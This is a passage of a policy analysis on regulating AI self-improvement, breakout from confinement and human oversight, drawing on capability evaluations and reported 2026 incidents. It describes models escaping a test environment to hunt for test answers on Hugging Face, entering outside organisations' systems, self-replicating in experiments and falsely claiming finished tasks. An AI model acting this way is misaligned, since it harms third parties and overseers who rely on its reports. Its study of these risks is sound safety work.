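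*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experimental judgement directly. It gave AI models eight open-ended problems like those AI developers work on, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The models could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code so that a model's programming skill would not affect its score. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

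The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. A run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of their final results, however much of the 40 hours they used, has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, without accelerating.

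The models' experiments were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so this is weak evidence about how models compare with people. The problems also came with a quick and accurate way to score each attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance.

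*TasteVal* did not test whether models can choose a problem, and the evidence that they can is weaker. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The AI agents fell well short. They sometimes missed the right directions, but the bigger problem was that they failed to turn those directions into the approaches researchers went on to use. This comparison partly measures how much a model resembles human researchers, so a model could score poorly for a good idea that nobody else had. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a different weakness in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

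Models also manage less in real laboratories than their benchmark scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's own work and 41 times the figure from Google's. Laboratories in late 2026 therefore seem to be between delegated experiments and experimental judgement. Their models can run a research project that someone has defined well, but there is little sign that they can run the laboratory.

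### Has progress already sped up?

If the loop had become strong, progress should be accelerating, and one set of data suggests that it is. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

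AI may have contributed to this, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that an explanation crediting AI has to fit the data better than this one.

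Other measures show a smaller change or none. Two indices of general capability have no break like the one in the loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Anthropic's scores on another index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR thinks AI probably drove much of that gain but has no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

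In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the commentator nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents sped up Anthropic's progress. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain the change. That year OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to predict text. Anthropic may have got the same boost from this training a year later.

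AI does a growing share of AI research, and some measures of progress have accelerated, but nobody has shown that AI's contribution caused the acceleration. A law that applied only once AI had caused an acceleration would therefore be very hard to enforce. Enforcement may not become easier, because METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that models' research skills are getting harder to measure.

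### Would AI want to improve itself?

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. Many accounts of AI risk assume that such systems would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib writes of AI's "fears" and "wants", but his argument requires only that a system acts as if it had them.

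People worry that if they build a more capable AI, it might pursue different goals and push them aside. Salib points out that an AI would face the same danger in building its successor. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger system to collect steel. The stronger system then dismantles the first AI's hardware. Giving both systems the same goal might not help, because they would still compete for metal if each earned credit only for the paper clips it made itself.

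The outcome would depend on the order in which AI gained three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to make a stronger system share its goals. Salib thinks human-level intelligence is enough to recognise the danger but not to ensure shared goals, which people have not worked out how to do either. He therefore predicts that, if it were up to the AI, progress would pause at about the human level. Competition might still push individual systems to improve themselves, but he cites game theory research suggesting that AI systems could cooperate to resist that pressure more easily than people can.

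The obvious reply is that the AI would not decide whether to improve itself. Salib concedes that people might build superintelligence without any help from AI, and companies already direct their models to work on the next generation. In the growth equation, research effort rises because developers assign more research to AI, whatever the AI would choose, so a model with no aims beyond its current task could drive recursive self-improvement just as well.

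*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents with goals of their own might falsify the results of safety experiments or put bugs into code. A model that wanted to prevent its replacement might do the same, and its developer would probably try to train this behaviour away. Salib's argument is more reassuring about an escaped system with no developer to direct it. It gives little reason to exempt companies from a ban, and a ban that covered only AI acting on its own initiative would miss most of what companies are doing.

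### Safeguards without a ban

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has begun a series on this problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because one team might use a model to complete code while another lets the same model choose which experiments to run.

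Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds, which they developed at a workshop of 20 experts from several countries. A laboratory crosses the first when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. Their test is whether giving up the agents would reduce the laboratory's productivity more than dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. Losing half the staff would lower output by about 50% if output depended only on headcount. If AI makes staff 1.4 times as productive, giving it up would lower their output by 29%. If it makes them 4 times as productive, the figure in Anthropic's own report, giving it up would lower their output by 75%. By that rough calculation, Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold, though anyone is unlikely to run the experiment that would confirm it.

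AI crosses the second threshold when it can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. "Rapidly" means within about a year, and "little help" means help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Little compute" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, which is a high limit by present standards. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

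Before AI reaches the first threshold, developers should understand in detail how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. Before it reaches the second, they should promptly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and secure their software against theft, including by the AI itself.

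These safeguards would make sabotage and secret projects easier to detect. Clymer and colleagues expect most of them to take more than two years to prepare, and protection against the best-equipped attackers would be especially expensive. But a company could meet all four and still automate its research as fast as it liked, so preventing that would also require a legal limit.

### Human approval of each training run

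The simplest way to draw the line would be to require a person to approve every training run. This rule builds on the Beijing statement, which allows self-improvement only with human approval and assistance. It would catch an agent that started training a new model by itself, and signing off on a run takes almost no effort.

But a signature proves very little, and Clymer and colleagues say the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Their own safeguards suggest that the person approving a run would have to understand how the system had been trained and tested, and could not rely on another AI to judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. Each approval could take days of expert work, and the work would become harder as AI wrote more of the code.

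The rule would also have to define a training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. If people had to approve only the final runs, AI could direct all the experiments and present them with a finished design. If they had to approve every experiment, they would soon either slow the laboratory down badly or start approving experiments without reading the plans. Even counting the runs could be difficult. In *TasteVal*, one model regularly bundled several training runs into a single experiment.

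Some improvements need no training. Jaffe and Sherburn made one model spend more time reasoning between experiments, and it became about 1.4 times as efficient. The confidence interval is wide enough to include no gain, but if the effect is real, a rule requiring approval for training would not cover it.

### A ban on AI designing its successor

A ban on AI designing its successor, which is close to ControlAI's rule for found systems, would address the fear more directly. It would prohibit a laboratory from telling a model to plan and build the next one. People would have to make the main design decisions themselves instead of just approving a model's.

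Its weakness is that people and AI systems design a modern model through thousands of small choices about data, code, rewards and tests, rather than in a single act. If AI wrote 80% of the training code and engineers chose the overall structure, it would be unclear whether AI had designed the model. As with ControlAI's rule, the effect would depend on how strictly courts judged such cases, and a strict reading would force leading companies to give up much of the way they work now.

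A company might also get around a ban that refers only to a model's "successor" by having the model improve a different model, which then improves the first. The ban could close that loophole by covering all AI models, but it would then cover much more ordinary work.

Clymer and colleagues describe a second route to self-improvement, which they call recursive learning. A model generates training data, learns from it, and then generates better data, while the training method stays the same. The model never designs anything, so a ban would have to mention training data explicitly to cover this route. Such a ban would affect established methods, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which AI models evaluate the outputs of other AI systems.

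### A limit on the share of research directed by AI

A law might instead allow AI to direct no more than, say, half of a laboratory's research compute. This would permit code completion and delegated experiments, and would start to restrict laboratories when AI chose the experiments. The growth model gives this limit some support, because Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the boost from better experimental judgement grows with the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. If people directed half of those experiments, the boost would be half as large.

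Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated whether recursive self-improvement could sustain itself if recent trends continued. In a fully automated laboratory, it could across most of the plausible range of estimates for how much more useful a better AI researcher is. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, it could only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. This is the best quantitative argument for keeping people involved in AI research. But it assumes that trends from small problems on a single chip hold for the largest laboratories, and Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

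A percentage limit is also easy to satisfy on paper. A researcher who picks the first item on a list that an AI wrote has formally directed the experiment. A laboratory that doubled its total compute could double the amount that AI directs without changing the percentage. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research, so there is no public baseline. Inspectors would need access to detailed records of research compute, which companies guard closely.

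Limiting the share of experiments that AI may direct would sacrifice more output as models improved. If AI uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as people do, as in *TasteVal*, a laboratory that let AI direct half of its experiments would get 1.65 times the output of an all-human one. That is 28% less than if AI directed all of them. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, the loss would reach about 45% within half a year. Laboratories would therefore be more tempted to cheat as the limit became more important.

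### A limit on the pace of progress

The remaining option is to limit how fast models improve, regardless of who does the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for this purpose. Laboratories would agree on a series of limits, and none would cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

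Within weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published the company's loss curve and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He was eager to work on shared measures, but thought that loss had drawbacks as a measure that a complete system would need to address.

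A pace limit would catch a sudden acceleration whether it came from AI, people or more chips, so nobody would have to decide who or what had designed each improvement. It would also catch the gains from better algorithms that a compute cap misses, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss even if compute stays the same.

However, a limit on loss would cover only pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Such a limit would encourage laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Lorica also notes that laboratories could look for better training methods while they waited for the limit to rise, then advance quickly once it did.

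Laboratories would also have to agree on a test text. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which rivals cannot use. But a public text might end up in the training data and make a model's loss misleadingly low.

A pace limit would restrict all pretraining, including work in which AI played no part. A laboratory staffed entirely by people would have to stop at the limit, while one run entirely by AI could continue below the limit if it met the monitoring conditions. A pace limit is therefore a capability cap that rises in steps, and it would forbid recursive self-improvement only when the results came too fast.

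## When can an AI system be said to be able to break out?

Whether a system can break out depends partly on what confines it. A model that could never leave a computer with no network connection might easily leave a carelessly configured cloud server. Tests of the model alone therefore cannot measure its ability to break out.

To enforce a rule like ControlAI's, which forbids a system to leave its designated environment, a regulator would have to fill in five blanks:

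An AI system with its safeguards set to G can break out of environment E if, in at least a fraction p of its attempts, it gains control of a computer that E should keep out of its reach, using at most T hours and C dollars.

E is the reference environment, the standard confinement in which everyone tests. The time and cost limits matter because a model can keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents can solve harder tasks with more computing power.

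The success rate matters because developers run their models many times. If a system escapes in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one escape in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding separate programs that block them. Testers often switch safeguards off to find out what the underlying model can do. Anyone who stole the model could also run it without the blocking programs.

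### The self-replication studies

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made an early claim that AI had crossed this line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they told two AI systems to replicate themselves. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to 32 systems.

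Each system ran inside a container, software that separates a program from the rest of a computer. It had ten trials of up to two hours each, or 40 minutes for smaller models. A trial succeeded if a complete copy of the system, including the model and the software that made it an agent, was running in a second container and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, and two succeeded in seven of their ten trials. One successful model had about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

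But the setup makes this weak evidence of breakout. The instructions gave each system the address and login it needed to request a second machine. That machine had a suitable chip, and the system could read its own model files. Pan and colleagues define self-replication as copying onto a device that the system has access to, so they assumed the access that confinement is meant to prevent.

The systems still had to plan the steps themselves and find and install missing software. Pan and colleagues also tested the whole process, whereas earlier company tests had covered only parts of it. They measured whether a system can install itself on a machine that is open to it, a step an escaped system would need to take but not an escape in itself.

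*RepliBench*, AISI's 2025 set of tests, covers more of the obstacles. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's files, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies, and keeping them running outside human control. AISI tried seven models on its 20 families of tasks. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% in 15 families, but in only nine on the hardest versions. The models failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on model files and to keep copies running.

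AISI reasons that a model that cannot do every one of these tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, although one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. A regulator could therefore use such a benchmark to conclude more confidently that a system cannot replicate than that it can, provided the system was trying. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, or refused to continue after recognising that they were in a simulation. The scores are also more than a year old, and AISI was already seeing rapid improvement.

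### The simulated company networks

AISI also measures hacking on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. AISI reports that the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. It would count as able to defeat the network if the law required success in a quarter of attempts, but not if the law required success in half.

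In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company doing commercially sensitive research, and AISI deliberately left no route into it. Each model started on one machine, with access to the network but no login to the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's computers. It received the objective and no further help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and the median time and cost of a success:

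| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

With a 24-hour time limit and a required success rate of 50%, GPT-6.2 Astra would count as able to defeat Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra would not. With a one-week limit, both would probably count.

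*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than attacking a well-defended company. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also gave the models easier access to protected services than AISI had intended. But AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

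The network was also unusual because it was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services. A developer that wanted to isolate a dangerous model would restrict its connections much more tightly than Zero Energy did. The results are strong evidence that these models can take over computers they have no permission to use, but weaker evidence that they could escape from a system built to confine them.

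Tests on other targets also show how much whether a system can break out depends on its environment. The security-testing company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 39% of those rated hard, and none of those rated elite.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, two companies disclosed that their models had reached real outside systems during tests. OpenAI (2026) announced that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had got out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

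This was a breakout in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI had designed the environment to prevent it. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The comparison is imperfect, since the prototype may have done the decisive part of the breakout, but it fits the view that a model can break out of one environment and not another.

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open by mistake. The models didn't have to defeat any confinement, so these incidents reveal little about their ability to break out.

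Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate would fall well below a legal threshold of one success in a thousand, even though the runs affected three organisations.

### A strict and a loose definition

Regulators could fill in the five blanks in very different ways. A strict definition counts more systems as able to break out, so a ban that uses it prohibits more of them. These two versions are illustrations:

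| Blank | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (E) | A well-secured company network with automated protection and nobody watching | An isolated facility with current security updates and a security team on duty |
| Time (T) | One week | One day |
| Cost (C) | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Success rate (p) | 1 attempt in 100 | 1 attempt in 2 |
| Safeguards (G) | Off | On |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both easily meet the strict definition based on AISI's results, although OpenAI could object that the configuration error helped them. GPT-5.6 Sol's status is unclear. A tester would need 299 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts, but AISI completed only about a dozen runs with each of the newer models. The outcome for Sol would depend on whether the law required the developer to prove the model safe or the regulator to prove it dangerous.

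None of these tests shows whether any model meets the loose definition, because AISI ran them with the safeguards off and no security team. Safeguards seem to be improving. GPT-6 Astra declines 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures reported by SecurityWeek. But if attempts were independent, someone who made 20 against Astra would still have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

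Regulators would also need to specify the date of the reference environment. If they kept the same network for years, new models would defeat it through flaws that everyone else had already fixed. If they updated it, a model's legal status could change even though the model had not, as it could under the Global Call's cyber red line.

OpenAI's threshold shows the problem with leaving parts of a definition unspecified. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The definition has no time limit, budget or success rate. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as "High", the level below. One expert argued that if the incident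 did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

Constantin reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and still launched it in November 2026. A strict ban on breakout ability would therefore cover at least one leading model already in use. A government that wanted such a ban could have the model withdrawn, ban the conduct instead of the ability, or allow the ability only under strong enough confinement.

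### Withdrawing the models

Like any limit on ability, withdrawing a system leaves a margin of safety if safeguards and confinement fail. OpenAI has already done this once, after the July incident, when it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred researchers from using it. But it had never intended to release the prototype, so it gave up much less than it would by withdrawing a product with paying customers.

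Customers would also lose a tool for defending themselves. After the incident, OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models so that Hugging Face could strengthen its security. Attackers could turn instead to open-weight models, which anyone can download and no company can recall. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra will appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances. Still, a withdrawal that covered only closed models might delay attackers by less than a year.

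### Banning the conduct

A ban on entering other people's computers without permission would let security teams keep their tools. It would also have covered all the July incidents, including Anthropic's, in which no confinement failed.

Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to comply. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest of the three models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated cases, not a controlled comparison. Results for OpenAI's models conflict. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions, according to SecurityWeek, but AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

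A conduct ban would also apply only after the harm had begun, and the victims might not know about it. Of the affected organisations, the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Enforcement would therefore depend heavily on companies searching their own records and reporting what they found. The law would also have to hold companies responsible for their systems' mistakes, because one of Anthropic's models carried on after wrongly concluding that it was still in a simulation.

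### Matching confinement to ability

The third option follows most directly from the relational definition. A developer could keep a highly capable model if it showed that the model's environment would contain it, but would have to strengthen that environment as models improved.

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that during its own tests, agents it had given internet access had exceeded the limits of their task and acted against real people. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. It could resume most of the work by October, after a delay of about two months, and did not have to give up any model permanently.

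Developers learn how capable a model is by testing it, but they have to confine it before they test it. OpenAI's models escaped during this kind of test. Developers would therefore have to design the confinement for a more capable model than they expect. Even specialists have underestimated recent models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold for much longer than it did.

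Confinement is also harder once a model is on sale. Customers want an agent that can reach other systems, for example to repair a company's servers, so they cannot isolate it. They could restrict its permissions and watch what it does, but many would rely on networks less carefully secured than Zero Energy. Matching confinement to ability is therefore the best of the three options for models inside a laboratory, but for models already on sale it would have to be combined with safeguards and a ban on the conduct.

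## What counts as operating without human oversight?

A company that cannot isolate an agent can still have people supervise it, but "human oversight" can mean four different things. A person might approve each action before the system takes it, watch the system and step in if something goes wrong, or only be able to shut it down. Or the developer might prove, before anyone runs the system, that its effects will stay within stated limits. An agent that runs overnight with a reliable off switch but nobody watching can be shut down, but it is not being monitored.

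Rules that sound alike therefore require different things. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which defines human oversight in law, combines several of these requirements.

| Kind of oversight | When people have to act | Rule that demands it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before every action | Article 14, but only for identifying people remotely from their faces or other bodily features |
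| Watching and stepping in | While the system runs | Article 14, for high-risk systems |
| Being able to shut the system down | In an emergency | The Global Call's termination principle, and Article 14 |
| Proving limits in advance | Before the system runs | *A Narrow Path*'s ban on unbounded systems |

### Approving every action

Having a human approve each action is the strictest form of supervision, and it quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes 60 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check an action. Each hour, the agents take 60,000 actions, which require 500 hours of review, so the company needs 500 reviewers working at all times. If each reviewer works 40 hours of the 168-hour week, the company must employ 2,100 people, before allowing for holidays. If the agents become twice as fast, it needs twice as many reviewers.

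The reviewers would also find it hard to stay alert. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents together propose six harmful actions an hour, but a reviewer who checks 960 actions in an eight-hour shift will see a harmful one only about once every ten shifts.

Many people stop approving each action once they are used to an agent. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent proceed without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had switched from approving actions to watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

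The following month, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. A user who accepted every request without reading it would have made the same choice 93% of the time. Most of the requests may have been harmless, though, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how many of them users read.

A company could save money by having software pick out the risky actions for people to review. If the software flagged 1% of all actions, five reviewers could be enough instead of 500. But nobody would review a harmful action that the software missed.

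### Watching and stepping in

OpenAI uses a version of this arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards can slow, pause or stop a task, including a long-running agent task, and that the user may then have to review what was flagged. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. Users who see many false alarms may start dismissing them unread, as they might with requests for permission.

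OpenAI also monitors its models for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what their developers or users intended. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The comparison covers only behaviour the monitoring caught.

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for public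 authorities such as the police.

The EU AI Act's human oversight duties do not apply yet. They were among the duties that the European Commission proposed to postpone in 2025, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The final amendments moved the start date for systems in listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the start date is now August 2028, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes.

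Article 14 of the EU AI Act will do little about the systems that most worry supporters of property bans, because it covers only high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. An agent that rewrites an AI company's training code would normally fall outside the definition, however long it ran unattended.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate, which allows for degrees of oversight. Like Aguirre, he objects that limits on training compute miss the computation that agents do while running.

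A law might, for example, require a person to check an agent's work at least once an hour. According to Anthropic's figures from January 2026, this would have affected almost no use of Claude Code. It would have made a large difference to GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the Zero Energy network, which typically took more than 15 hours without human help. But time is a crude measure of danger, because an agent could delete a company's records within a minute of a check or spend a week harmlessly formatting documents.

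### Being able to shut the system down

The termination principle in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* requires only an off switch, which costs much less than employing reviewers. The switch must work immediately if people lose "meaningful human control", a phrase also used in talks on autonomous weapons. The campaign bases the principle on the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 statement with hundreds of expert supporters. The Guidelines oblige people to shut down a system that they can no longer control, but the Global Call's example requires only that they be able to. A company that had a working switch and chose not to use it would therefore still comply with the Global Call's example.

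In the forum discussion of *A Narrow Path*, a commenter pointed out that using a kill switch would be costly for the AI developer or the computing provider, which could make them slow to act. The commenter suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an AI Safety Board that could order a shutdown, but the order would work only if the company obeyed in time.

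A switch also works only on machines its holder can reach. If a system has copied itself to a stranger's server, turning off the original leaves the copy running. The termination principle therefore depends on confinement. Stopping a system can also be dangerous, for example if a surgical robot halts halfway through a cut, which is why Article 14 calls for a safe state as well as a stop button.

### Proving limits before the system runs

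ControlAI's ban on unbounded AI requires a safety case, but the safety case only needs to give a robust argument that the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern", even if it has them.

How much assurance this gives depends on which arguments a regulator accepts. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it from causing one.
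- It could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Only an argument that a system is incapable of the banned behavior resembles Miotti's bridge calculation. If a regulator instead accepted an argument that the system is trustworthy, the system could satisfy the ban with no known limit on what it could do.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, sets a higher standard. A bounded system could have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints. The essay describes a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are strong in the abilities people want and too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. A developer would have to state how limited the system's effects were, inside and outside its domain, and how easily people could interrupt them. The less certain those limits were, the more easily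 people would have to be able to interrupt the effects.

One of the essay's examples is an AI laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or lab-grown tissue. It would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. It must not be good at persuading people or know enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. A person, or a program that is not AI, would check each experiment for safety before it began. Approving every action is practical here because experiments are slow. If the assistant proposed ten a day and each took half an hour to check, one reviewer would need five hours a day.

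AlphaFold is the best evidence that bounded systems can be useful enough, since it has helped biologists a great deal but can do little else. The essay also argues that a drug-research model does not need to learn about politics or society. It notes that abilities do not always improve together, as OpenAI's o1 model was worse than the older GPT-4o at some language tasks.

That last argument dates from early 2025 and looks weaker now. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it showed the model formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while handling other tasks, such as booking a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. A bounded system would have to compete with such models for customers.

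Software engineering is an especially hard case. *Bounded AI might be viable* would forbid a coding agent the ability to plant security flaws, but, as with hacking, the harmful skill is largely the same as the useful one. The essay also rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, because people don't understand that domain well enough to set the bounds, though it would allow automating some subtasks that people can check. It leaves open whether the Goldilocks Zone exists. One reader objected that excellent reasoning in a narrow domain seems hard to get without general reasoning, and that somebody would build the more powerful AI anyway.

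Some researchers hope to obtain mathematical guarantees through an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, planned a programme of this kind. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) lists balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and optimising clinical trials among possible early uses.

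For a power grid, the world model could describe the power stations, lines and electricity demand. The specification might require that no line carry more than its rated load. A neural network would propose a schedule, and the operator would use it only if the verifier confirmed that it kept every line within its limit. Nobody would need to understand the network, because the proof would be about the schedule. The guarantee would be only as good as the grid model, but engineers know how to model grids well. They have no comparable model for a chat assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers.

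The main objection to a ban on unbounded AI is that nobody can yet prove that a large neural network itself will stay within set limits. Miotti conceded this for general systems, and *We have no science of safe AI*, by Janků, Reddel and colleagues, describes the same problem.

Developers can test a network instead, but ruling out rare failures takes many tests. The company's 1,000 agents would take 1.44 million actions a day. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one a day would be harmful on average, the company would need about 4.3 million tests without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

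### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

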